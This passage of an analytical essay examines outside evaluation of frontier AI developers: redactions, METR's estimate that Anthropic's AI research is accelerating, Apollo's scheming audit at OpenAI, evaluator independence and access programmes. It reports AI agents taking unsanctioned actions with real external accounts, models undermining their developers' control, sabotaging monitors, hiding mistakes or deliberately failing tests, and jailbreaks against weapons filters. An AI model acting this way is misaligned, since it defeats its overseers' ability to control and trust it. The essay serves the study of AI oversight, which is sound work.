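| What the developer can hold back | Any non-public information | On request, confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | On request, intellectual property and other non-public information; also all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can still disclose | Whether Anthropic used the right, and whether findings depended significantly on what it removed | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Access requests and their outcomes, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

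Developers seem to redact more as evaluators see more. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which relied on a single document. METR's spring report on four companies noted any redaction that was important to its conclusions. The November assessment drew on much deeper access, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. So embedding evaluators brings them closer to the company but widens the gap between what they know and what they can tell the public.

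The amount of redaction probably also depends on a report's subject. A report on how fast a company is improving its models is full of facts rivals would want, while a report on whether a model deceives people might contain few. Apollo's reports therefore won't necessarily be as heavily redacted as METR's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's right to explain the conditions and limits of its own work. Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's models rarely work against the company, and adds that OpenAI removed two of the three supporting experiments from the report. Readers can't examine those two experiments, but they know to give the conclusion less weight. The right also gives OpenAI a reason to remove less, because a long list of removals looks bad. But readers still can't tell whether the company took out trade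 secrets or the most worrying details, since Apollo's description of the removals would be much the same in either case.

#### Conversations with staff

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is sensible because an engineer might misremember something or speak carelessly, and such a remark shouldn't become an official finding about the company.

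Still, staff are often the best source on what the documents leave out. An engineer might mention that nobody has time to read the monitor's alerts at weekends. Apollo could check this if it had the log of when people opened the alerts. Without the log, it would depend on OpenAI to confirm something unflattering about itself. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn only that it had declined to attest to a statement, not whether the statement was false, secret or embarrassing. A bank examiner who can question the engineer under oath doesn't need the company to confirm what the engineer said.

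#### Models that only the company uses

Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which is probably the most serious restriction in any of these agreements. The case for embedding evaluators rests largely on risks that arise inside the company before release, but the public will get results only for released models. If an unreleased model turned out to be much more deceptive than the released ones, Transluce could not publish that result.

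OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee. Because the committee is separate from management, its access to the full evidence is a safeguard if it is willing to act on what it learns.

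Charnock and colleagues want to go further, with continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a senior employee formally accountable for the company's response. The company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and report on its progress. Later, evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to a government body. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have fixed lengths of four months and six weeks. A company that releases or retrains models every few weeks could change a lot between assessments.

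### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

METR's November 2026 assessment is the first large test of what embedded work can give the public. METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could outpace the company's safety work and everyone else's ability to respond.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. An outsider with an API key would have had almost none of this access. METR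 took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement.

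#### How the estimate works

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score so that people can compare models from different years. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends a lot on the method of analysis. METR's alternatives ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which is below the confidence interval. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The confidence interval doesn't show which analysis is right, because it measures the uncertainty within one analysis and much of the disagreement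 is between analyses.

Access to unreleased models made a clear difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. The unreleased models made that interpretation hard to maintain, and adding recent ones raised the estimate from the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9.

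METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why progress had sped up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers that figure substantially uncertain. If the rate has doubled and the contributions add up, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR also thinks that factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

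METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a pity, because a forecast of faster progress depends more on that analysis than on the benchmark scores.

The limit to "well-specified tasks" is important because a benchmark question has a clear answer, while much of research consists of choosing which question to ask or noticing that an experiment was badly designed. AP (2026) soon left out this qualification, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR made.

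#### A misleading "not yet"

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible.

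METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". I expect most readers would imagine something like 1.5, so the criticism seems fair even though Anthropic's statement may have been literally true. Testing the model could not have revealed this problem, because it was in how Anthropic had reported its own evidence.

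METR's companion review found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, she wrote that, based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### What a reader can check

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative for them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and says that this table and the notes in the report cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

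Readers can use public benchmark scores to build a similar index for released models, check whether progress has sped up, and test how much different statistical choices change the answer. They can't verify the scores of unreleased models, and they have little evidence for judging the 80% or the missing bottlenecks, even though these parts matter most for the future.

One reason to believe METR about the rest is that its staff hadn't expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and people are usually more careful with evidence that makes them change their minds. METR also published figures that weaken its headline, including the 1.1 and the 1.4, which a team that wanted to exaggerate could have left out.

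But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together. Another competent team might have read the same evidence differently, and nobody outside can find out, so there is less reason to take METR's word for it than if everyone who saw the evidence had found it conclusive.

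This case also doesn't show that Anthropic will let evaluators publish whatever they find. Amodei had already named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern when he called for a slowdown, so METR's main finding supports his public position. A better test would be whether Anthropic let evaluators publish a finding that its safeguards don't work or that it had broken one of its own rules.

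Anthropic says it made the redactions to keep useful information from its rivals, which is plausible, and helping them could make the race worse. To make up for some of what readers lose, a second evaluator could examine the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agreed, or Anthropic could release parts of the evidence after a year, when they would be less useful to competitors. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and backs a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

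### Access and evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) asks how to ensure that outside evaluators' access produces useful results. Its title sums up a broader worry about the pledges. In three cases, the public gets much less information than the evaluators' access might suggest. METR and Redwood spent six days inside OpenAI without being able to query the model they were investigating. Transluce will see an internal model and publish nothing about it. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic but could publish less than half of its best evidence.

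Apollo Research raised a similar concern before it signed with OpenAI. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the developer's decisions. It proposed that a developer make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that its developer uses to align or control it:

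- The training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect reasoning that led to it.

Checking individual claims is better than asking whether a model is "safe", because the evaluator knows where to look. Cotra doubts that the field is ready to do this. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training made the models better behaved or merely taught them to pass. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company had run every test it claimed to, the tests could still be bad.

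I think Cotra is right about verifying the claims, but I also think Apollo can do useful work by trying to disprove them. One clear example of a model sabotaging its monitor during internal use would refute the third claim, even without a settled science of alignment. Finding no example would be much weaker evidence, and its strength would depend on how widely Apollo was able to look.

The two organisations were arguing about this in early December. OpenAI had adopted versions of all four claims as the scope of Apollo's pilot. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, then complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports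 that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models might act against users, or whether the safeguards would catch them if they did.

The signed terms may allow both readings. OpenAI divided Apollo's work into two stages and, for the first, promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints and to "relevant" training data. A company can select very little without breaking that promise. OpenAI may also have been describing only the first stage, while Meinke may have been thinking of the whole pilot.

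If Meinke is right, the restriction weakens some claims more than others. Suppose a model goes through ten stages of training, one of which accidentally rewards it for hiding its mistakes, and Apollo can examine one stage picked at random. Apollo would have a 10% chance of examining the faulty stage. Even if it examined one stage thoroughly and found nothing, it would learn little about the other nine. And no amount of training data can show whether the model misbehaved later when employees used it.

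Because Apollo is allowed to discuss its limits, the dispute at least became public less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, while there is still time to change the terms. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing a list of the models, training stages and internal uses that Apollo may examine, without revealing their contents.

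## Whether evaluators are independent of the companies they examine

Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI's terms while still working under them, even though it may need OpenAI's permission again next year. Not every evaluator would take that risk. Outsiders are useful mainly because they can report things that a company's own staff can't, so the company's ability to retaliate against them matters.

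Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their infrastructure. Evaluators can fall short in at least four ways. They lack financial independence if the company funds them or if they own its shares. They lack personal independence if they are married to, friends with or hoping to work for the people they are judging. They lack intellectual independence if they share the company's ideas about which dangers matter and what would count as evidence, because they then share its blind spots too. Their access is insecure if the company can withdraw it after an unfavourable finding.

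An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some ways and not others. A charity that takes no money from the developer may still need its consent to do the work, and a contractor the developer pays well may have no personal attachment to anyone who works there.

### The minimum conditions in AEF-1

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard by Stosz and co-authors that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need:

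- at least open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internals
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results

Evaluators should also be open about their methods. Kalkar and colleagues report a further rule that people should stand aside if they or anyone in their immediate family holds direct equity in the company under evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose a less strict rule, which would bar shareholders only from leading an audit.

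*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI among the Forum's founding members, so evaluators largely wrote this standard for themselves. This is a limited concern because most of the conditions are demands on developers, which evaluators have every reason to make strict. The rule on shares is the one that burdens evaluators. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

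Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. The published terms let it query a handful of models freely and give it six weeks for a fairly narrow question, which seems adequate. The pilot falls short on control over the results, because Transluce can't publish anything about internal-only models. METR and Redwood's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in looks worse, since the investigators couldn't query the model at all. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that the company may have limited that audit.

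AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and assumes that the evaluator already has access. An evaluator could therefore meet every condition in one evaluation and be denied access for the next. Neither the four conditions nor the rule on shares covers friendships or shared beliefs.

### Nonprofits that refuse developers' money

METR told Curi that it doesn't take funding from frontier developers. Transluce and its staff aren't accepting payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks. Anthropic likewise gave METR free tokens for its study of how fast AI research is speeding up.

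Free computing from a model provider only slightly weakens an evaluator's independence. When Adan and colleagues judge who controls an evaluator's resources, they count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, but count a provider's credits only partly, because the provider can withdraw them. The sums are modest, though. At AISI's average of about $10 for a long hacking run, 5,000 runs would cost $50,000, and METR has reportedly raised commitments of $71 million. METR could easily pay for its own tokens, but it can't buy permission to run a model that Anthropic hasn't released.

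A nonprofit that refuses fees still has to stay on good terms with the developer, as METR acknowledged about its spring report on four companies. But METR has published several findings that developers must have disliked, including its criticism of Anthropic's risk report. OpenAI also signed a new agreement with METR in November, less than three months after METR published its account of the Hugging Face break-in.

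In that case, the evaluator kept its access after an embarrassing report. But Kalkar and colleagues write that OpenAI and Anthropic were under mounting public and political pressure when they promised to let evaluators in, and dropping METR that autumn would have looked bad. It would be more telling if a developer invited back a critic when there was little public scrutiny.

Only organisations with generous donors can refuse fees, and evaluators already get their money from a small set of donors. If a donor's wealth is largely in AI companies' shares, an evaluator that refuses money from developers still has a conflict of interest.

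### Contractors and government institutes

Some developers pay for their evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues cite Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always suspect a loss of impartiality in a "pay-for-play business", so accreditors need to watch the evaluators. AI has no such accreditors yet. According to Fathom, many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might evaluate, and the field has no shared definition of a conflict of interest.

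People also question whether accountants are independent of the companies they audit, but an accounting firm with 500 clients can afford to lose one. There are only about five leading frontier AI developers. An evaluator that earned the same amount from each would lose a fifth of that income if it upset one of them.

Commercial evaluators do sometimes find problems their clients would rather not have. Representative Casar's office noted in an oversight letter to OpenAI that Irregular had identified an incident separate from the Hugging Face break-in. This is mildly encouraging, but the public can't know how many findings contractors have softened or kept quiet.

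AISI is a government institute funded by taxpayers, so a developer that dislikes a finding can't cut its budget. The developer can still withhold its next model, because the agreements are voluntary. AISI has nonetheless published findings that are awkward for developers. According to the same letter, it disclosed on 4 August that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions that the task didn't require, involving real external accounts and services.

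Governments, however, have their own reasons to withhold findings. American officials stopped CAISI from publishing for months, so an institute that is independent of the companies may still not be free to report what it finds.

Government institutes can also depend on one another. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by the institutes' international network and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. Kenya's researchers might not have been able to repeat the test if they had doubted a result.

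The paper also covers twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding or model access were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count being able to keep testing without a supplier's permission as part of independence. This dependence still matters in a dispute, because an evaluator who can't rerun a test will struggle to defend the result against a developer who can rerun it.

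### Spouses, friends and former colleagues

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who is now on the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

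That is a reasonable answer for the investigation, and nobody quoted in the article alleges that the marriage affected the findings. But it doesn't cover METR's later work at OpenAI under the November agreement. Having a spouse on the foundation's board seems a good reason for that investigator to stay out of the later work. AEF-1's rule on shares wouldn't require the investigator to do so, because a seat on a nonprofit's board isn't equity.

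Someone who moves from Anthropic to METR, as one employee did in September, is a harder case. They may know which logs exist, who reads the alerts, and which written procedures nobody follows. An outsider might need weeks to learn that. They may also have friends on the teams they examine, a contract that limits what they can disclose, or a grudge against the company. If they kept their Anthropic shares, the rule would stop them from evaluating Anthropic but not OpenAI, even though they might profit if OpenAI did badly.

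Evaluators who hope to work for a developer later have a similar conflict of interest. A researcher earning £65,000 at AISI could multiply their pay by moving to a company they have tested, so they have some reason to want to be liked there. This conflict is hard to regulate because the researcher may not have told anyone that they hope to move.

AI companies and safety officials gave Axios the standard defence that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating what models can do. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" today.

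This is a good argument for letting people with ties to AI companies work in the field, but a much weaker one for assigning them to audit those same companies. METR has at least 27 technical staff. If five of them had close ties to Anthropic (an invented figure), METR could still choose its six-person Anthropic team from at least 22 others. A four-person evaluator whose only expert on model internals used to work at Anthropic wouldn't have that choice, but the former employee could explain how the systems work and leave colleagues to judge the evidence.

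### When evaluators and developers think alike

Critics have also criticized people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. Shared views could bias an evaluator in either direction. Someone who expects a catastrophe may see danger in weak evidence, or may judge the developer that sounds most worried about it too leniently.

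Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture", meaning that independent evaluation has come to serve frontier companies and focus on catastrophic risk at the expense of everyday harms. They also have an interest here, because the company of one co-author, Chowdhury, evaluates everyday products such as AI that handles insurance claims. But the assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic have been narrow in the way they describe, mostly covering loss of control, monitoring and the speed of AI research.

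Shared assumptions can weaken an audit even if everyone is honest. Suppose a developer's team and an outside team each have a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If both rely on the same mistaken belief, such as that a model always writes down its real reasons, they could both miss it nearly 20% of the time. The outside team would then catch almost nothing that the developer's team missed, however well it was paid or protected.

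Evaluators can disclose shares they own and recuse themselves, but it is hard to see how recusal could work for their opinions. Kalkar and colleagues call for research on this problem. Meanwhile, they ask evaluators to state their value judgements openly and to record the version tested, the evidence and the analytical choices behind each finding. A developer could also give access to a second team with a different background. For example, a firm of professional hackers is likely to share fewer of an alignment researcher's assumptions than another alignment nonprofit would.

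### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company also need its staff to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

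Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and he says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR.

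Wang says the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never completed her request to remove it. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

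On 8 October they published a four-page letter. In it they denied leaking concerns to The Information, a news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

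Korbak's account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, and the public can't tell which is right because the company hasn't disclosed what each person did. Korbak and Wang say they were given quite different reasons for their firing, which is consistent with OpenAI either finding several separate violations or looking for pretexts. In 2024, OpenAI had fired two other researchers for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that one worked on a safety team and the other had spent time on one. These five cases are too few to show that OpenAI treats safety staff more harshly than others.

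The damage to outside evaluators doesn't depend much on who is right. An engineer who has read Korbak's account may now hesitate before telling METR that a monitor is broken. The three wrote that current employees were afraid to speak up, and worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. OpenAI didn't end the work. In November it offered narrower access than Altman had promised, but no public evidence connects that to the dismissals.

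A written list of what staff may tell evaluators, agreed beforehand, would help both OpenAI and METR. If OpenAI promised not to punish anyone who kept to the list, it could act on real breaches without frightening other staff.

### How credit rating went wrong

Before the 2008 financial crisis, as Kalkar and colleagues recount, banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies that graded how likely the securities they were selling were to pay out. A bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could try another. The agencies wanted repeat business, so they had a reason to be lenient, and securities backed by risky mortgages got top grades. Investors trusted those grades until the housing market collapsed.

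Shopping around can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency independently has a 30% chance of rating a doubtful security AAA. A bank that asks three agencies and publishes only the best rating gets AAA with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With ten agencies, the probability is about 97%.

A developer that chooses its evaluators and can end an assessment quietly has the same advantage over the public whether or not it pays them. METR's spring assessment, for example, allowed companies to drop out silently.

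The comparison is imperfect because AI evaluators don't give a single grade, and there are too few of them for developers to shop around much. But a larger pool would make shopping around easier, so training many more evaluators while still letting developers choose among them would be risky.

### What the remedies would cost in people

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. The law would require each developer to pay a fee in advance into a common fund run by a separately governed administrator. Qualified evaluators would submit plans for each job. A committee would check the evaluators' competence, security and conflicts of interest, and compare prices only among the plans that passed. The developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but couldn't choose a more favorable one.

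The administrator would pay evaluators for completed stages of work, such as delivering the evidence, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Ruling out a bonus for failures seems wise, because an evaluator paid per fault would soon report many trivial ones.

Parts of this already exist in other industries. American drug companies have paid fees towards the regulator's reviews of their products since 1992. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a firm to pay for an independent review, and sometimes appoints the reviewer itself. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. That is about $22 million a year, enough for roughly 20 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. The Oversight Board still depends on Meta to top up the trust, which is why Kalkar and colleagues want the fees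 to be compulsory.

Even with a fund, the developer would control its servers, so the law would also have to require it to give evaluators access. The committee would need members who understand frontier evaluations and have no ties to developers, and such people are hard to find for the same reason that evaluators are.

Other remedies restrict who may do the work. A cooling-off period would keep people from examining a former employer for a year or two, or from joining a company they had just examined. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. American law has placed a similar ban on financial auditors since 2002, barring them from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A ban for AI evaluators would have to let them report weaknesses in enough detail for the company to fix them, as METR did after testing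 Anthropic's monitoring.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves | Effect on the number of eligible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing developers' money | Dependence on fees | The developer still chooses the evaluator | Shrinks it to organisations with donors or public funds |
| Pooled fees | Dependence on one client | Control of access | Probably enlarges it |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping around; being dropped after a bad finding | Friendships and shared views | Little change, and more work for newcomers |
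| Recusal of shareholders | A direct stake in the result | Shares in rivals; hopes of a job | Shrinks it, separately for each developer |
| Cooling-off period | Loyalty to a recent employer | Older friendships and shared views | Shrinks it, especially among people with inside experience |
| Ban on selling advice | Leniency to win other contracts | Dependence on the evaluation fee itself | Could drive out large consultancies |

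Pooled fees could increase the number of evaluators because good ones without rich donors could afford to take part. Kalkar and colleagues also propose setting aside some of the fund for training, shared methods and new entrants.

The number of testers a cooling-off period excludes depends on how widely it applies. Suppose there are 150 outside testers, the middle of the likely range, and 30 of them left a developer in the past two years, ten from each of three companies. If the rule covers only a person's former employer, 140 people can still examine each of those companies, compared with 120 if it covers all developers.

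Those losses are more serious if the 30 recent leavers are among the few people who have seen a developer's training and monitoring systems from the inside. If only 40 of the 150 have that experience, including all 30 leavers, the narrow rule leaves 30 such people for each developer and the wide rule leaves ten. These numbers are invented, but the narrow rule would do less harm, and it deals with the loyalty that matters most.

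A rule against evaluators joining a developer after they leave would remove nobody from today's pool, but it could deter newcomers. A 25-year-old choosing between AISI and a frontier company would already earn much less at AISI, and might turn the job down if it also kept them from joining a developer for two years afterwards.

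## Whether access programmes bring in more evaluators

Rules that keep former employees and shareholders out of audits would do less harm if many new evaluators were coming in, and several schemes could attract them. Developers give researchers free use of their models, pay outsiders who find flaws, and take part in public contests. Researchers have asked for legal protection for people who test models without permission. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and examine it.

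An access programme can have many participants without adding many evaluators. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a programme for at least 500 times as many people as the likely number of outside testers. It runs through 2027 and includes GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. But its purpose is to help scientists, mathematicians and engineers make discoveries, and using ChatGPT for that work, such as to check a proof, is different from evaluating it.

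An access programme widens scrutiny if people outside the usual organisations can choose the question, run the test, publish the result and repeat the test later. A doctor in Nairobi, for example, might suspect that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about drug doses in Kiswahili. If she can only mark answers that someone else has generated, she can't follow up a strange one with a different prompt. If she can't publish, hospitals won't hear about the problem. If her access ends after one study, she can't find out whether the next model is any better.

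| Scheme | Choose the question | Run the test | Publish the result | Repeat the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research credits | Yes, within broad topics | Yes, on released models | Terms seldom public | Only with a new award |
| Bug bounties | No, the company sets the scope | Yes | Often needs the company's consent | While the bounty is open |
| Public contests | Mostly no | Yes, briefly | Mainly the organisers | Rarely |
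| Legal protection | Yes | Yes, on released products | Yes, after warning the company | Yes |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes | Yes |
| Joint government tests, for institutes that don't lead | Sometimes | Sometimes | Jointly | No documented right |
| EU access to platform data | Yes, if it concerns a "systemic risk" | Yes, on data the platform supplies | Yes, within privacy limits | Only while approval lasts |

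### Research credits

According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 of credit, valid for 12 months, to use on any of its publicly available models. Applicants can propose their own questions, and OpenAI particularly wants researchers with little money or institutional support. So people can decide what to study even if a specialist evaluator might never hire them.

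A $1,000 credit pays for about 100 long hacking runs at AISI's average of about $10 each, or ten attempts at each of ten tasks. If a short question and its answer cost one cent, the same credit would cover 100,000 of them, which is plenty for the doctor in Nairobi. Credits are therefore much better suited to testing how a released product treats ordinary users than to testing for dangerous abilities.

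Adan and colleagues compared the published terms of such programmes, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. None offered long-term access that renews automatically, so someone who finds a fault this year may need the developer's approval to check next year whether it is still there. None of the commercial programmes published its rules on what researchers may publish. Some opportunities also close quickly. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to frontier AI, excluded three programmes because their deadlines had passed before the researchers recorded the terms.

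### Bounties and contests

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw that meets the company's conditions. Anthropic has tried both a bounty and an open contest on filters meant to stop a model from helping with weapons. In the bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. The prize was up to $15,000, and nobody won it. For the contest, in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version for about a week, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got past all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across all the questions.

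The two groups spent similar hours but attacked different systems. The version in the bounty refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical to use, while the later version, which the public attacked, was more lenient. Some of the public's success may therefore have come from the easier target rather than from a crowd finding what a smaller group misses.

Contests can also attract many people for very little time each. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, about 2,200 people attacked models from eight companies in 50-minute turns. If each person took one turn, the total was about 1,870 hours, roughly what one full-time tester works in a year. A contest may still be a good way to discover talent, because some visitors will be unusually good at attacking models.

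In these cases, the company or the organisers chose what to investigate. Anthropic was paying for weapons-related jailbreaks, so a participant who noticed that the model hid its mistakes would have earned nothing for it.

Practitioners disagree about how far bounties can extend to AI flaws. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, said that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Rumman Chowdhury had argued in the opening keynote that AI is harder, because its outputs vary and the cause of a harm is hard to identify. Ellis's view fits jailbreaks, which a company can usually confirm by trying them. Tendencies such as bias are closer to what Chowdhury described, since a single bad answer proves little and someone has to run hundreds of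 comparisons.

### Testing without permission

Most people who could test a chatbot have an ordinary account and are not in an access programme. If they test how often the model will write scam emails, the company may close their account as it would a criminal's.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two commitments for companies. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided the researchers follow established practice for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would prevent companies from closing these researchers' accounts. The most important condition is that a company must not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Otherwise it could decide that an embarrassing study was in bad faith.

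Companies reasonably worry that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Reporting rules help to tell the two apart, because a criminal is unlikely to warn the company and wait for a fix. But AI had no settled reporting rules in 2024. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said at the Stanford workshop that he often didn't know whom to report a flaw to. A flaw in a model's API also affects every company that has built a product on that API.

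The law may also protect some testers better than others. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections cover security research but need to explicitly cover research on bias, discrimination and harmful outputs too. A tester who shows that a chatbot produces racist output might therefore have less legal protection than one who gets it to leak data.

Legal protection would place little burden on developers, and it would let outsiders do all four things with released products. It is unclear how many more people would start testing. Geiger himself said that real examples of research abandoned for fear of legal trouble would help the case for protection, which suggests advocates didn't have many.

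### Models that anyone can examine

Newcomers have the most freedom with open-weight models. If they have enough hardware, they can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and record its activations without asking permission. The developer cannot take the files back after an unfavourable result.

The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so findings about them aren't badly out of date. But catching an open-weight model deliberately failing tests shows only that such behaviour is possible, and perhaps how to detect it. It doesn't show whether Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra does the same, or how Anthropic or OpenAI monitors its internal agents.

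### Twelve African projects

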